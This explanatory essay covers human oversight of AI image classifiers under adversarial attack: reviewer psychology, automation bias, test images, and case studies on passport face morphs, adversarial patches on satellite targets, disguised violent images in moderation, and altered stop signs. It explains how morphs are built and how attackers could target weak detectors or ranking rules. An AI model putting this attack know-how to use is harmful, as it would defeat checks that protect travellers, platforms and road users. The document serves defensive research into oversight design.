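In the 28-hour queue, a reviewer would see a real attack about once every 112 images, or every 19 minutes. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), using an artificial baggage-screening task in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, Wolfe and a larger team repeated the test with realistic X-ray images of bags, and misses rose from 20% when half the bags held a target to 46% when 2% did.

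People tend to miss rare targets even when they often see targets of other kinds. When Wolfe and colleagues mixed several kinds of target, people missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. A reviewer who often sees sticker attacks might therefore overlook the first attack of another type.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert readers of mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. The experts missed 30% of the cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common, according to the summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

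Reviewers may do even worse when targets are as rare as attacks could be. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see, so rarity might not explain the whole gap.

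This matters for the random audits described earlier, because an auditor of this system would see one attack in every 10,000 images. If auditors caught 27% of the attacks they saw, rather than the assumed 80%, the chance that a 2% audit would catch at least one of 100 attacks would fall from about 80% to about 42%.

### Rarity changes willingness more than eyesight

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 1 to 30% of displays held a target with one in which 40 to 60% did. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent" (Hedges' g = 1.80 for the shift in response bias), but their ability to tell displays with a target from those without did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias,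 so the true shift could be smaller.

In the earlier comparison of two reviewers, rarity makes people more like the cautious Reviewer B.

The shift can be sensible. Signal detection theory gives the response bias that minimises the total cost of a reviewer's errors:

c = (1/d′) · ln[(clean images / attacked images) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

The 28-hour queue has about 111 clean images for every attacked one. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best c is about 2.4, which would produce about four false alarms but catch only 9% of the attacks. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is about 0.05, and the reviewer catches 83% of the attacks but raises about 1,460 false alarms. Reviewers need to know how much worse a miss is, because trying to make as few errors as possible would lead them to let most attacks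 through.

People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which they looked at fewer objects and answered "absent" faster. Cutting the time per image from ten seconds to five would halve the team's hours but could make reviewers give up even sooner.

Some misses happen because the reviewer presses the wrong button. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that searchers can get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button and press it too soon. A button for correcting the last answer would be a simple precaution.

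None of these experiments used adversarial images, and how well they apply depends on the attack. Finding a small patch in a busy street is much like searching for a knife in a bag. Judging whether a whole photograph looks tampered with is closer to sorting single items into categories, where rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people who received no feedback broadened a category when its members became rare. In a face-matching task, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. Reviewers who seldom learn whether they were right may therefore miss fewer whole-image attacks than the baggage figures suggest, but raise more false alarms.

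A detector also changes how common attacks seem to reviewers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI systems sort mammograms by risk, a reader given the high-risk group sees more cancers than usual and may unconsciously change how readily they raise an alarm. In the example above, cutting the detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the share of real attacks in the queue from 0.9% to 47%. If reviewers then missed 7% of the attacks instead of 30%, as in the 2005 experiment, they would catch 84 of the 90 instead of 63. A more precise detector could therefore improve reviewers' accuracy as well as reduce their workload.

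### Attention during a long session

Rarity also makes the work monotonous, and vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, fades with time. Tag and colleagues cite research showing that performance declines significantly over tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

In experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, people watched a simulated bank of surveillance cameras for two hours. The university reports that 108 people took part after half an hour of training. When only two threats occurred in a session, participants failed to detect them correctly about 45% of the time, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). People can therefore do badly in a long, quiet session, but measuring how much of the failure came from fatigue would require comparing equally frequent threats early and late in the session.

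In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If that holds for image review, reviewers will miss some attacks that would be obvious to an attentive person.

### Accepting the model's wrong answer

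Even attentive reviewers may accept a model's wrong answer because of automation bias, the habit of relying on the model without checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

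| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop in accuracy reflects both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice, so it overstates the harm. The suggestions were also simulated, and were wrong far more often than a good product's would be. Even so, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the advice was wrong, though they had seen only ten demonstrations that the system worked. A reviewer of attacked images may have seen the model answer correctly thousands of times.

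Experience protected people better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI findings. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the study does not establish that experts are immune.

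Both studies involved difficult judgements, where wrong advice is harder to reject than an "ambulance" label on a clear photograph of a tank. The greater danger is therefore a hard image that the model labels harmless, such as a well-made deepfake or an X-ray with a partly hidden weapon. The reviewer is more likely to let such an image through, both because of the model's label and because attacks are rare in the reviewer's experience.

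People can also trust a model too little, which five radiology societies call algorithmic aversion in their joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) note in *Position* that a few conspicuous errors often make users hesitate to rely on a system again. Attacks that cause visible errors can therefore lower people's trust in the model's later correct advice.

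### Inserting test images

One remedy for the low-prevalence effect is to make targets seem less rare. Many countries require airports to use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots the picture learns immediately that it was a test. Authorities use the system mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, but it may also help them find real threats.

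Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among L shapes. In a control block, 10% of the 250 displays contained a T. Another block scattered 50 additional test displays among the real ones. Every test display contained a T, and a red circle afterwards showed the student where it was. The students found more of the real targets in the block with tests and hardly ever raised false alarms in either block.

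The benefit did not extend to targets that the tests left out. In the next experiment, students looked for both T and O. If every test contained a T, they got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os, and vice versa. When 20% of the tests contained a particular letter, students got slightly better at finding that letter.

The tests raised the share of real targets that 32 students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at shapes that resembled the target in most of the tests, but did not look at more items before answering "absent". A final experiment suggested that the tests help mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than by giving feedback.

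Test images must therefore resemble the attacks that reviewers are likely to meet. Tests with conspicuous stickers would probably not help reviewers notice a worn-looking traffic sign or a faint perturbation, and the tests would not help with a new attack until someone added examples of it.

In a 2013 study, baggage screeners examined five sets of X-ray images. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where the screeners detected them better. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth set, where threats were rare again.

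Caruso and colleagues found, however, that the low-prevalence effect was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every display, probably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that no target was there. Giving feedback only on the tests avoids this. Researchers have also told people that they missed targets that did not exist. This false feedback can increase detection, but exaggerated versions have made people too ready to raise an alarm, and a team using it would have to mislead its own reviewers.

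The main drawback of test images is the time they take to review. Becker and colleagues added 50 tests to 250 real displays in their first experiment and 50 to 150 in the next. At those rates, the 28-hour queue would take between 34 and 37 hours. Test images may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried in 2007. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. The students' results are more encouraging, but the students were looking for simple letters that were ten times as common as attacks in the 28-hour queue.

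### Shorter sessions

Rotating reviewers limits how long each one has to concentrate. US airport screeners work at the X-ray for no more than 30 minutes at a time, but Speed, Silva and colleagues say it is unclear where this limit came from. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, they propose ways to test whether 30 minutes is the best length and whether the limit should differ between people. Research on declining attention makes the limit plausible, but its use at airports is not evidence that it works.

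Rotation requires more trained people. If reviewers spend every other half hour on other work, each contributes four hours of review in an eight-hour shift. Clearing the 28-hour queue then takes seven people instead of three and a half.

### A second reader

A second reader adds less the more their misses overlap with the first reader's, as with a person and a model. If each reader misses 30% of attacks, 9% get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 30% when their misses are identical.

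How much a second reader helps depends on why the first one missed the target. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely random, whereas people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. A second reader should therefore be good at catching an obviously wrong label that a tired colleague missed, but would help much less with a faint perturbation or a convincing deepfake that hardly anyone notices.

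The direct evidence on whether a second reader helps find rare targets is mixed. Pairs who searched together did no better with rare targets in the 2007 experiments, but a later study that Becker and colleagues cite found that double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two readers, so a team that already uses two readers might gain little by adding test cases.

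Having two people read every image would double the reading time from 28 hours to 56. If either reader can raise an alarm and each wrongly rejects 1% of clean images, false alarms would rise from about 100 to as many as 199. The hybrid confirmation tree needs fewer second readings, but no second person looks when automation bias or a difficult image leads the first to agree with the model's wrong answer.

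### When there are more images than reviewers can check

If the team has only eight hours for a queue that needs 28, it can check 2,880 images. If it picks them at random, they will include about 26 of the 90 attacks.

The team can reduce the harm by ranking images by consequence:

priority = chance of an attack × harm if the system acts on a wrong answer

Reviewers can rank images by multiplying the chance of an attack by the possible harm. An image with a 1% chance of being an attack and a possible harm of 1,000 units scores 10. One with a 20% chance and a possible harm of 10 units scores only 2, so it is reviewed later. The chance usually comes from a detector that an attacker may be able to fool. The harm is a safer guide when it depends on what the system uses its answer for, such as unlocking a door, because changing the pixels does not change that use.

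The closest experimental evidence, from *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, concerns what people look for within an image. Unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Telling reviewers which attacks matter most may therefore help, but they will probably still neglect the rarest ones. Ranking attacks may also keep low-priority ones from ever reaching a person, and attackers who learn the ranking can concentrate on those.

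The team also needs a rule for the 7,209 images that nobody has time to check. If the system accepts the model's answers for them, about 64 detected attacks succeed. Holding the images until someone is free stops those attacks but also delays about 7,145 clean images. The case for holding them is based on this arithmetic rather than on trials with reviewers.

Holding everything for review also makes the system easier to disrupt by flooding the queue. A compromise is to hold only images where a wrong answer could do serious harm and accept the model's answer for the rest. If a delay would itself be dangerous, the system needs another cautious action it can take without waiting for a person.

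## Division of labour at borders, in image analysis, in moderation and in driving

A passport office can hold a suspicious photograph for days, but a car that misreads a stop sign may have only seconds before it reaches the junction. The table compares four settings, and its entries on time, skill, visibility and delay describe typical conditions, not measurements. The last row covers only the border studies below and the attacks described in earlier sections.

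| | Border control | Satellite and aerial images | Content moderation | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Seconds at a gate, days at a passport office | Minutes or longer | Seconds per post, hours for a fact-check | A few seconds at most |
| Reviewer's skill | Trained staff, very uneven at spotting altered faces | Specialist analysts | Moderators trained in the platform's rules | Ordinary drivers |
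| Visibility of the attack | Often none | Visible on the ground, but tiny in the image | Obvious for disguised violence, poor for a good fake | Visible, but looks like dirt or damage |
| Cost of delay | Queues and missed flights | Usually low, high in an emergency | Harmful posts keep spreading | Possible crash |
| Who decides first | Gate or officer | Model picks out objects | Model filters posts | Car |
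| Who can overrule | Officer, then a second inspection | Analyst | Moderator, sometimes after an appeal | Driver, if watching the road |
| Tests under attack | Professionals and detectors, separately | Models alone | Models alone | Models alone |

### Passport photographs that match two people

A face morph is a blend of two people's photographs that looks like both of them. A common method marks the same points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, and calculates positions in between:

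new point = α · (point on A) + (1 − α) · (point on B)

The program bends both faces to fit the new points and blends their colours in the same proportions. With α at 0.5, each person contributes half. If the tip of A's nose is 200 pixels from the top of the picture and B's is 210, the morph's is 205.

Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, explain how the fraud works. Person A, who has no criminal record, applies for a passport using a morph of A and person B, whose record prevents international travel. The passport office accepts the morph because it looks enough like A's earlier photographs, and B then travels on A's passport. Checks for forged paper or printing find nothing because the document is genuine. Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, say fraudsters have turned to genuine passports because modern security features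 make altered ones easy to spot.

An ordinary adversarial image fools the model, but a person can still correct the mistake. A morph resembles the traveller, so the officer and the face recognition system tend to make the same mistake, and combining them gives much less protection. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, the leading face recognition algorithms tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have become much more accurate over seven years but hardly less vulnerable to morphs.

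Nobody knows how common morphs are. Traditional border security and immigration checks uncovered the known cases, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guide for passport offices and border agencies.

### How well officers and detectors spot morphs

Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested professionals from more than 40 countries, most of them government employees. In one task, 469 of them judged 400 pairs of photographs, each with one suspect and one trusted image. In the other, 410 judged 180 photographs on their own, as a clerk handling a first passport application might. The researchers had retouched many of the morphs to remove visible flaws, and printed and scanned some of them.

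The professionals averaged 64.1% with a trusted photograph and 59.0% without one. Each score is the average of the share of morphs they caught and the share of genuine photographs they accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

| Group | With a trusted photograph | Suspect photograph alone |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% | 61.5% |
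| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| ID experts | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Students | 56.9% | Not tested |

The border guards' figures may be wrong. In both tasks they are identical to those of a miscellaneous group of other staff, and the group scores are inconsistent with the overall averages, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.

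Scores varied far more between individuals than between professions. With a trusted photograph, they ranged from 19.75% to 99.5%. Twelve of the 44 face comparison experts scored above 90%, while about a quarter of the case handlers scored below 50%. Length of training in face comparison or document examination made no significant difference to scores on either task. An agency choosing staff for this work would therefore learn more from testing them on morphs than from their years of service.

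Godage and colleagues also ran four detection algorithms. The table shows the results for digital morphs before retouching.

| Judge | Morphs missed | Genuine photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *With a trusted photograph* | | |
| Professionals | 39% | 37% |
| Detector using deep face features | 0% | 4% |
| Detector using surface texture | 0% | 100% |
| *Suspect photograph alone* | | |
| Professionals | 38% | 45% |
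| Ensemble detector | 30% | 30% |
| Hybrid detector | 3% | 77% |

According to the abstract, people did worse than all four algorithms, but the texture detector was useless because it classified every photograph as a morph. The single-photograph detectors were only somewhat better than people. On retouched morphs that had been printed and scanned, the hybrid detector scored 56.7% and the professionals scored 54.2%.

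The deep-feature detector clearly beat the professionals, although this test used photographs of only 48 people. Biometric Update reports that in NIST's tests, which use images the developers have never seen, one of the leading detectors catches about 72% of morphs while flagging 1% of genuine photographs. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.9, compared with about 0.6 for the professionals with a trusted photograph. A person with a d′ of 0.6 who flagged only 1% of genuine travellers would catch about 4% of morphs. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images, but the gap is very large.

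Border work is also harder than the experiment in some ways. Participants could zoom in and take breaks, whereas an officer with a queue has much less time. Two thirds of the photographs in the second task were morphs, but an officer may go years without seeing one, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

### Warnings and practice

Telling people about face morphs helps them spot crude ones. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017), 28 people who knew nothing about morphing decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They accepted 68% of the half-and-half morphs. Another 42 people were told about morphing, received tips on spotting it and could answer "morph", and their error rate was 21%. Godage and colleagues point out that the images in such early experiments had many visible flaws. With better morphs, Kramer and colleagues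 found no clear benefit from training.

In the study by Godage and colleagues, practice seemed to help when participants had a trusted photograph for comparison. Their accuracy rose from 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 69.5% on the last hundred, and the website told them their score after each hundred. But the pairs came from the same 48 people, so participants may have learned those faces as well as the signs of morphing. Accuracy did not clearly improve on single photographs.

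### Why an officer needs new evidence

Suppose a border agency installs the detector that catches 72% of morphs, and an officer rechecks each flagged pair and clears those that seem genuine. At the professionals' average error rates, the officer would clear about 63% of the wrongly flagged pairs, sparing many innocent travellers, but would also clear 39% of the flagged morphs. If the officer's errors are independent of the detector's, the share of morphs caught would fall from 72% to 44%.

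The procedure that Ngan and Grother suggest gives the officer more to work with. After a detector flags a traveller, the officer looks for flaws in the passport photograph and for differences from the traveller, such as a missing scar or an ear of another shape. The officer then takes a new, high-quality photograph and compares three images: the passport photograph (M), the first photograph from the gate (X) and the new one (Y). Face recognition software should give similarity scores in this order:

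score(M, X) < score(M, Y) < score(X, Y)

The two photographs taken on the same day should match best. If the passport is genuine, the better photograph should also match it well. If the score for M and Y is far below the usual score for two photographs of one person, and the passport is fairly recent, the passport photograph may be a morph. Ageing, injury and surgery can also lower the score, so a low score does not prove that the photograph is a morph.

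Fingerprints or an iris scan can provide stronger evidence if the passport contains them. Countries often collect these in person, so they are harder to manipulate than a photograph sent by post. The officer then helps mainly by obtaining evidence that the attacker did not supply.

Passport office staff do not have the traveller in front of them, but they may have a database of photographs. When someone renews a passport, staff can compare the new photograph with all of that person's earlier ones and search the whole database for similar faces. A genuine photograph should return the applicant's old pictures with very high similarity scores, while a morph may return pictures of two different people with somewhat lower scores.

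Both kinds of agency must choose how readily the detector raises an alarm. Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport office could set the threshold so that its reviewers can investigate each day's false alarms. At an automated gate, false alarms from the morph detector add to those from the face matcher. The agency could make the matcher less strict to keep the queue moving, but it would then let through more people using someone else's passport. Loosening the matcher might reduce security by more than the detector improves it, depending on how common each type of fraud is.

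Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out of the system one of the most effective defences. If an official watches the passport photograph being taken and the camera sends it directly to the agency, the applicant cannot submit a morph. This takes an official's time for every applicant, and some applicants have to travel a long way, but it is much easier for the official than finding a well-made morph afterwards.

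### Combining face examiners with an algorithm

There is better evidence for teams on the ordinary task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested several kinds of expert, students and algorithms on a difficult set of faces. The experts included forensic examiners, who write reports for courts, and facial reviewers, who make quicker decisions, for example on visa applications (UNSW, *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes*, 2018). Both groups and the super-recognisers did better than fingerprint examiners and students, but individual scores varied widely.

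Phillips and colleagues then averaged judgements that examiners and algorithms had made separately. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. Simple averaging was enough to produce complementarity between human and machine in a task close to border work.

The images were not adversarial, and the same averaging can do harm when an attack has fooled the algorithm. Suppose each judge rates a pair from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). An examiner compares a morphed passport photo with the traveller and answers −1, while the algorithm answers +3. The average is +1, so the team accepts the passport. Two examiners who both answered −1 would have rejected it.

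The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a post from an EU-funded border research project, recommends another way of combining people with morph detectors. The detector decides the cases in which it is highly confident, and an examiner decides the rest. The post says that such combinations can outperform either alone, but names no study. A skilled attacker would also aim for morphs that the detector confidently accepts, and no examiner would check those. Ngan and Grother report that detectors working from a single photograph are often very poor on morphs made by unfamiliar software. These detectors may still be highly confident on such images.

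The choice of expert also matters. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 37 super-recognisers with 16 forensic examiners on a very hard professional test. The two groups were similarly accurate, but super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards "same person", whereas examiners were slow and careful and favoured neither answer. A border queue favours fast decisions, but a leaning towards "same person" makes accepting a morphed photograph more likely. Examiners would fit better in the second inspection, where they would have time to work.

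### Satellite and aerial images

Analysts of satellite and aerial images usually have minutes to examine an image, and they can often compare it with an earlier one or request another. Typically, a model searches a large area and marks possible vehicles or buildings, and an analyst checks the marks. The analyst can easily reject a false mark, but an object the model missed is a bigger problem because nothing directs the analyst to it.

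The attacker often has no access to the image file, since the satellite sends it directly to its owner. The attacker must instead change the scene, for example by laying a pattern over a vehicle as an adversarial patch. The patch has to work at whatever angle and in whatever light the next picture is taken. A second image from another direction is therefore a useful check on the first, provided that someone has a reason to request it.

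People may also lose some of their usual advantage in satellite images. Most of the earlier examples assumed a clear photograph of a tank. At half a metre per pixel, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers only 14 by 7 pixels. A trained analyst can recognise it partly from tracks, shadows and neighbouring vehicles, but someone without that training might not.

Whether analysts can search images without the model depends on the size of the area. At half a metre per pixel, 100 square kilometres contain 400 million pixels, or about 200 full computer screens. At ten seconds a screen, an analyst could view them all in 33 minutes. That is practical for one airfield and its surroundings but not for a whole country, where the analyst could check only a sample. The review tool by McCoppin and colleagues displays metadata beside each image, which could help analysts notice an odd source or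 time.

### Moderation and fact-checking

Large platforms receive too many posts for people to review them all, so a model screens them first. Moderators then review the posts that the model flags or users report. With an attack like the one by Nie and colleagues, which made models classify violent images as safe, moderators would seldom see those images unless users reported them.

User reports do not depend on the model. Suppose, for illustration, that one viewer in a thousand reports a violent image. The chance of at least one report is then 50% after about 700 views and 95% after about 3,000. A platform that sends every reported image to a person, even when its model calls the image safe, would therefore find most disguised images fairly early. But people would already have seen those images, and groups of users could flood the review queue with false reports.

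Viewers and moderators cannot rely on spotting a convincing deepfake by eye. More time helps if fact-checkers use it to look beyond the picture, for example by searching for an earlier version of the video, finding out who first posted it, or asking the person shown whether the event took place. A perturbation that fools a detector does not change this evidence. The detector can still help decide what to check first, but a result of "real" should not end the inquiry.

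The platform also has to decide what to do with the post during the check. A video that gains 10,000 views an hour will get 60,000 views during a six-hour check. As a compromise between leaving the post up and removing it, the platform can show it to fewer people until the check is finished. This suits a doubtful clip of a politician the day before an election better than a disguised violent image, which a moderator can judge in seconds.

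### Driving

Handing control to the driver is too slow to correct a sudden misreading. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres a second. If it misreads a stop sign from 40 metres away and the driver takes two seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, 12 metres remain. Braking hard takes about 14 metres, so the car stops just beyond the stop line. If the driver takes three seconds, the car has passed the sign before braking starts. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would travel 83 metres in three seconds. These response times are assumptions, but even a quick response uses up most of the distance.

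A driver may get no warning of an attack. The car alerts the driver when its software detects a problem, but a successful attack makes the software give a wrong answer with high confidence. Only a driver who is already watching the road could notice that the car is not slowing down when it should. An operator in a remote control centre has the same difficulty, and sending video and commands adds delay.

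The protection therefore has to be in the car. The car can compare the camera's reading with a map that records the stop sign, which a sticker does not change, and slow down if the two disagree. The map may be out of date, but slowing down is a fairly cautious response whether the camera or the map is wrong, as long as the car does not brake sharply in front of traffic.

People can still prevent later mistakes. A remote operator can help a car that has already stopped and cannot decide what to do. Reviewers can later examine places where the cameras of several cars disagreed with the map, find the altered sign, have it cleaned and warn other vehicles. Like a random audit, this review comes too late to help the first car but can protect many others.

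### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, and override or stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

A further rule covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a surveillance camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the places where a false match does most harm. It probably doesn't cover ordinary passport gates either. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA,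 Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes identification as searching for a match in a whole population, whereas a gate compares a traveller with one passport.

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks providers must guard against. It requires an appropriate level of protection but sets no minimum accuracy under attack. This duty is separate from human oversight, so a provider probably could not meet it just by adding a reviewer.

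Neither duty applies yet. Under the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must generally comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

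### Whether two confirmations are independent

Two people who check a match separately are not independent if both see the face that the machine selected, because both start from the same suggestion. They also face the same hard comparison as the machine, because a face search returns the people who look most like the suspect. The table, whose figures are all invented, shows what could happen when the machine selects the wrong person.

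| How the two people check | Each one confirms | Both confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows which face the machine chose, and their errors are unrelated | 20% | 4% |
| Both see the machine's match, and their errors are otherwise unrelated | 40% | 16% |
| Both see the machine's match, and the same look-alikes fool both | 40% | 25% |

In the last row, half of the wrong matches are close look-alikes. Each person confirms 70% of these and 10% of the rest. If the second person also knew that the first had confirmed the match, the share of wrong matches that both confirm could approach 40%, and the second check would add almost nothing.

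The law does not rule out such weak checks. The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the two people may come from the same organisation and one may be the person operating the system. AESIA's guide repeats the two-person rule without explaining how to keep the checks independent.

An organisation could go beyond what the rule requires by showing each reviewer several faces in random order, without scores or any sign of which one the machine selected, and letting them answer "none of these". It could also hide the first reviewer's answer from the second. This would reduce the influence of the machine's choice, although close look-alikes would still fool both reviewers.

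AESIA suggests a forced-error mode, in which the system deliberately gives wrong answers to test how far its users trust it. The same tests could measure whether two reviewers' errors are independent. If each reviewer confirms 40 of the same 100 planted wrong matches, they would both confirm about 16 of the same ones if their errors were independent. If they share 25 or more, the second confirmation adds less assurance than it appears to, and the organisation should change what the reviewers see before they decide.
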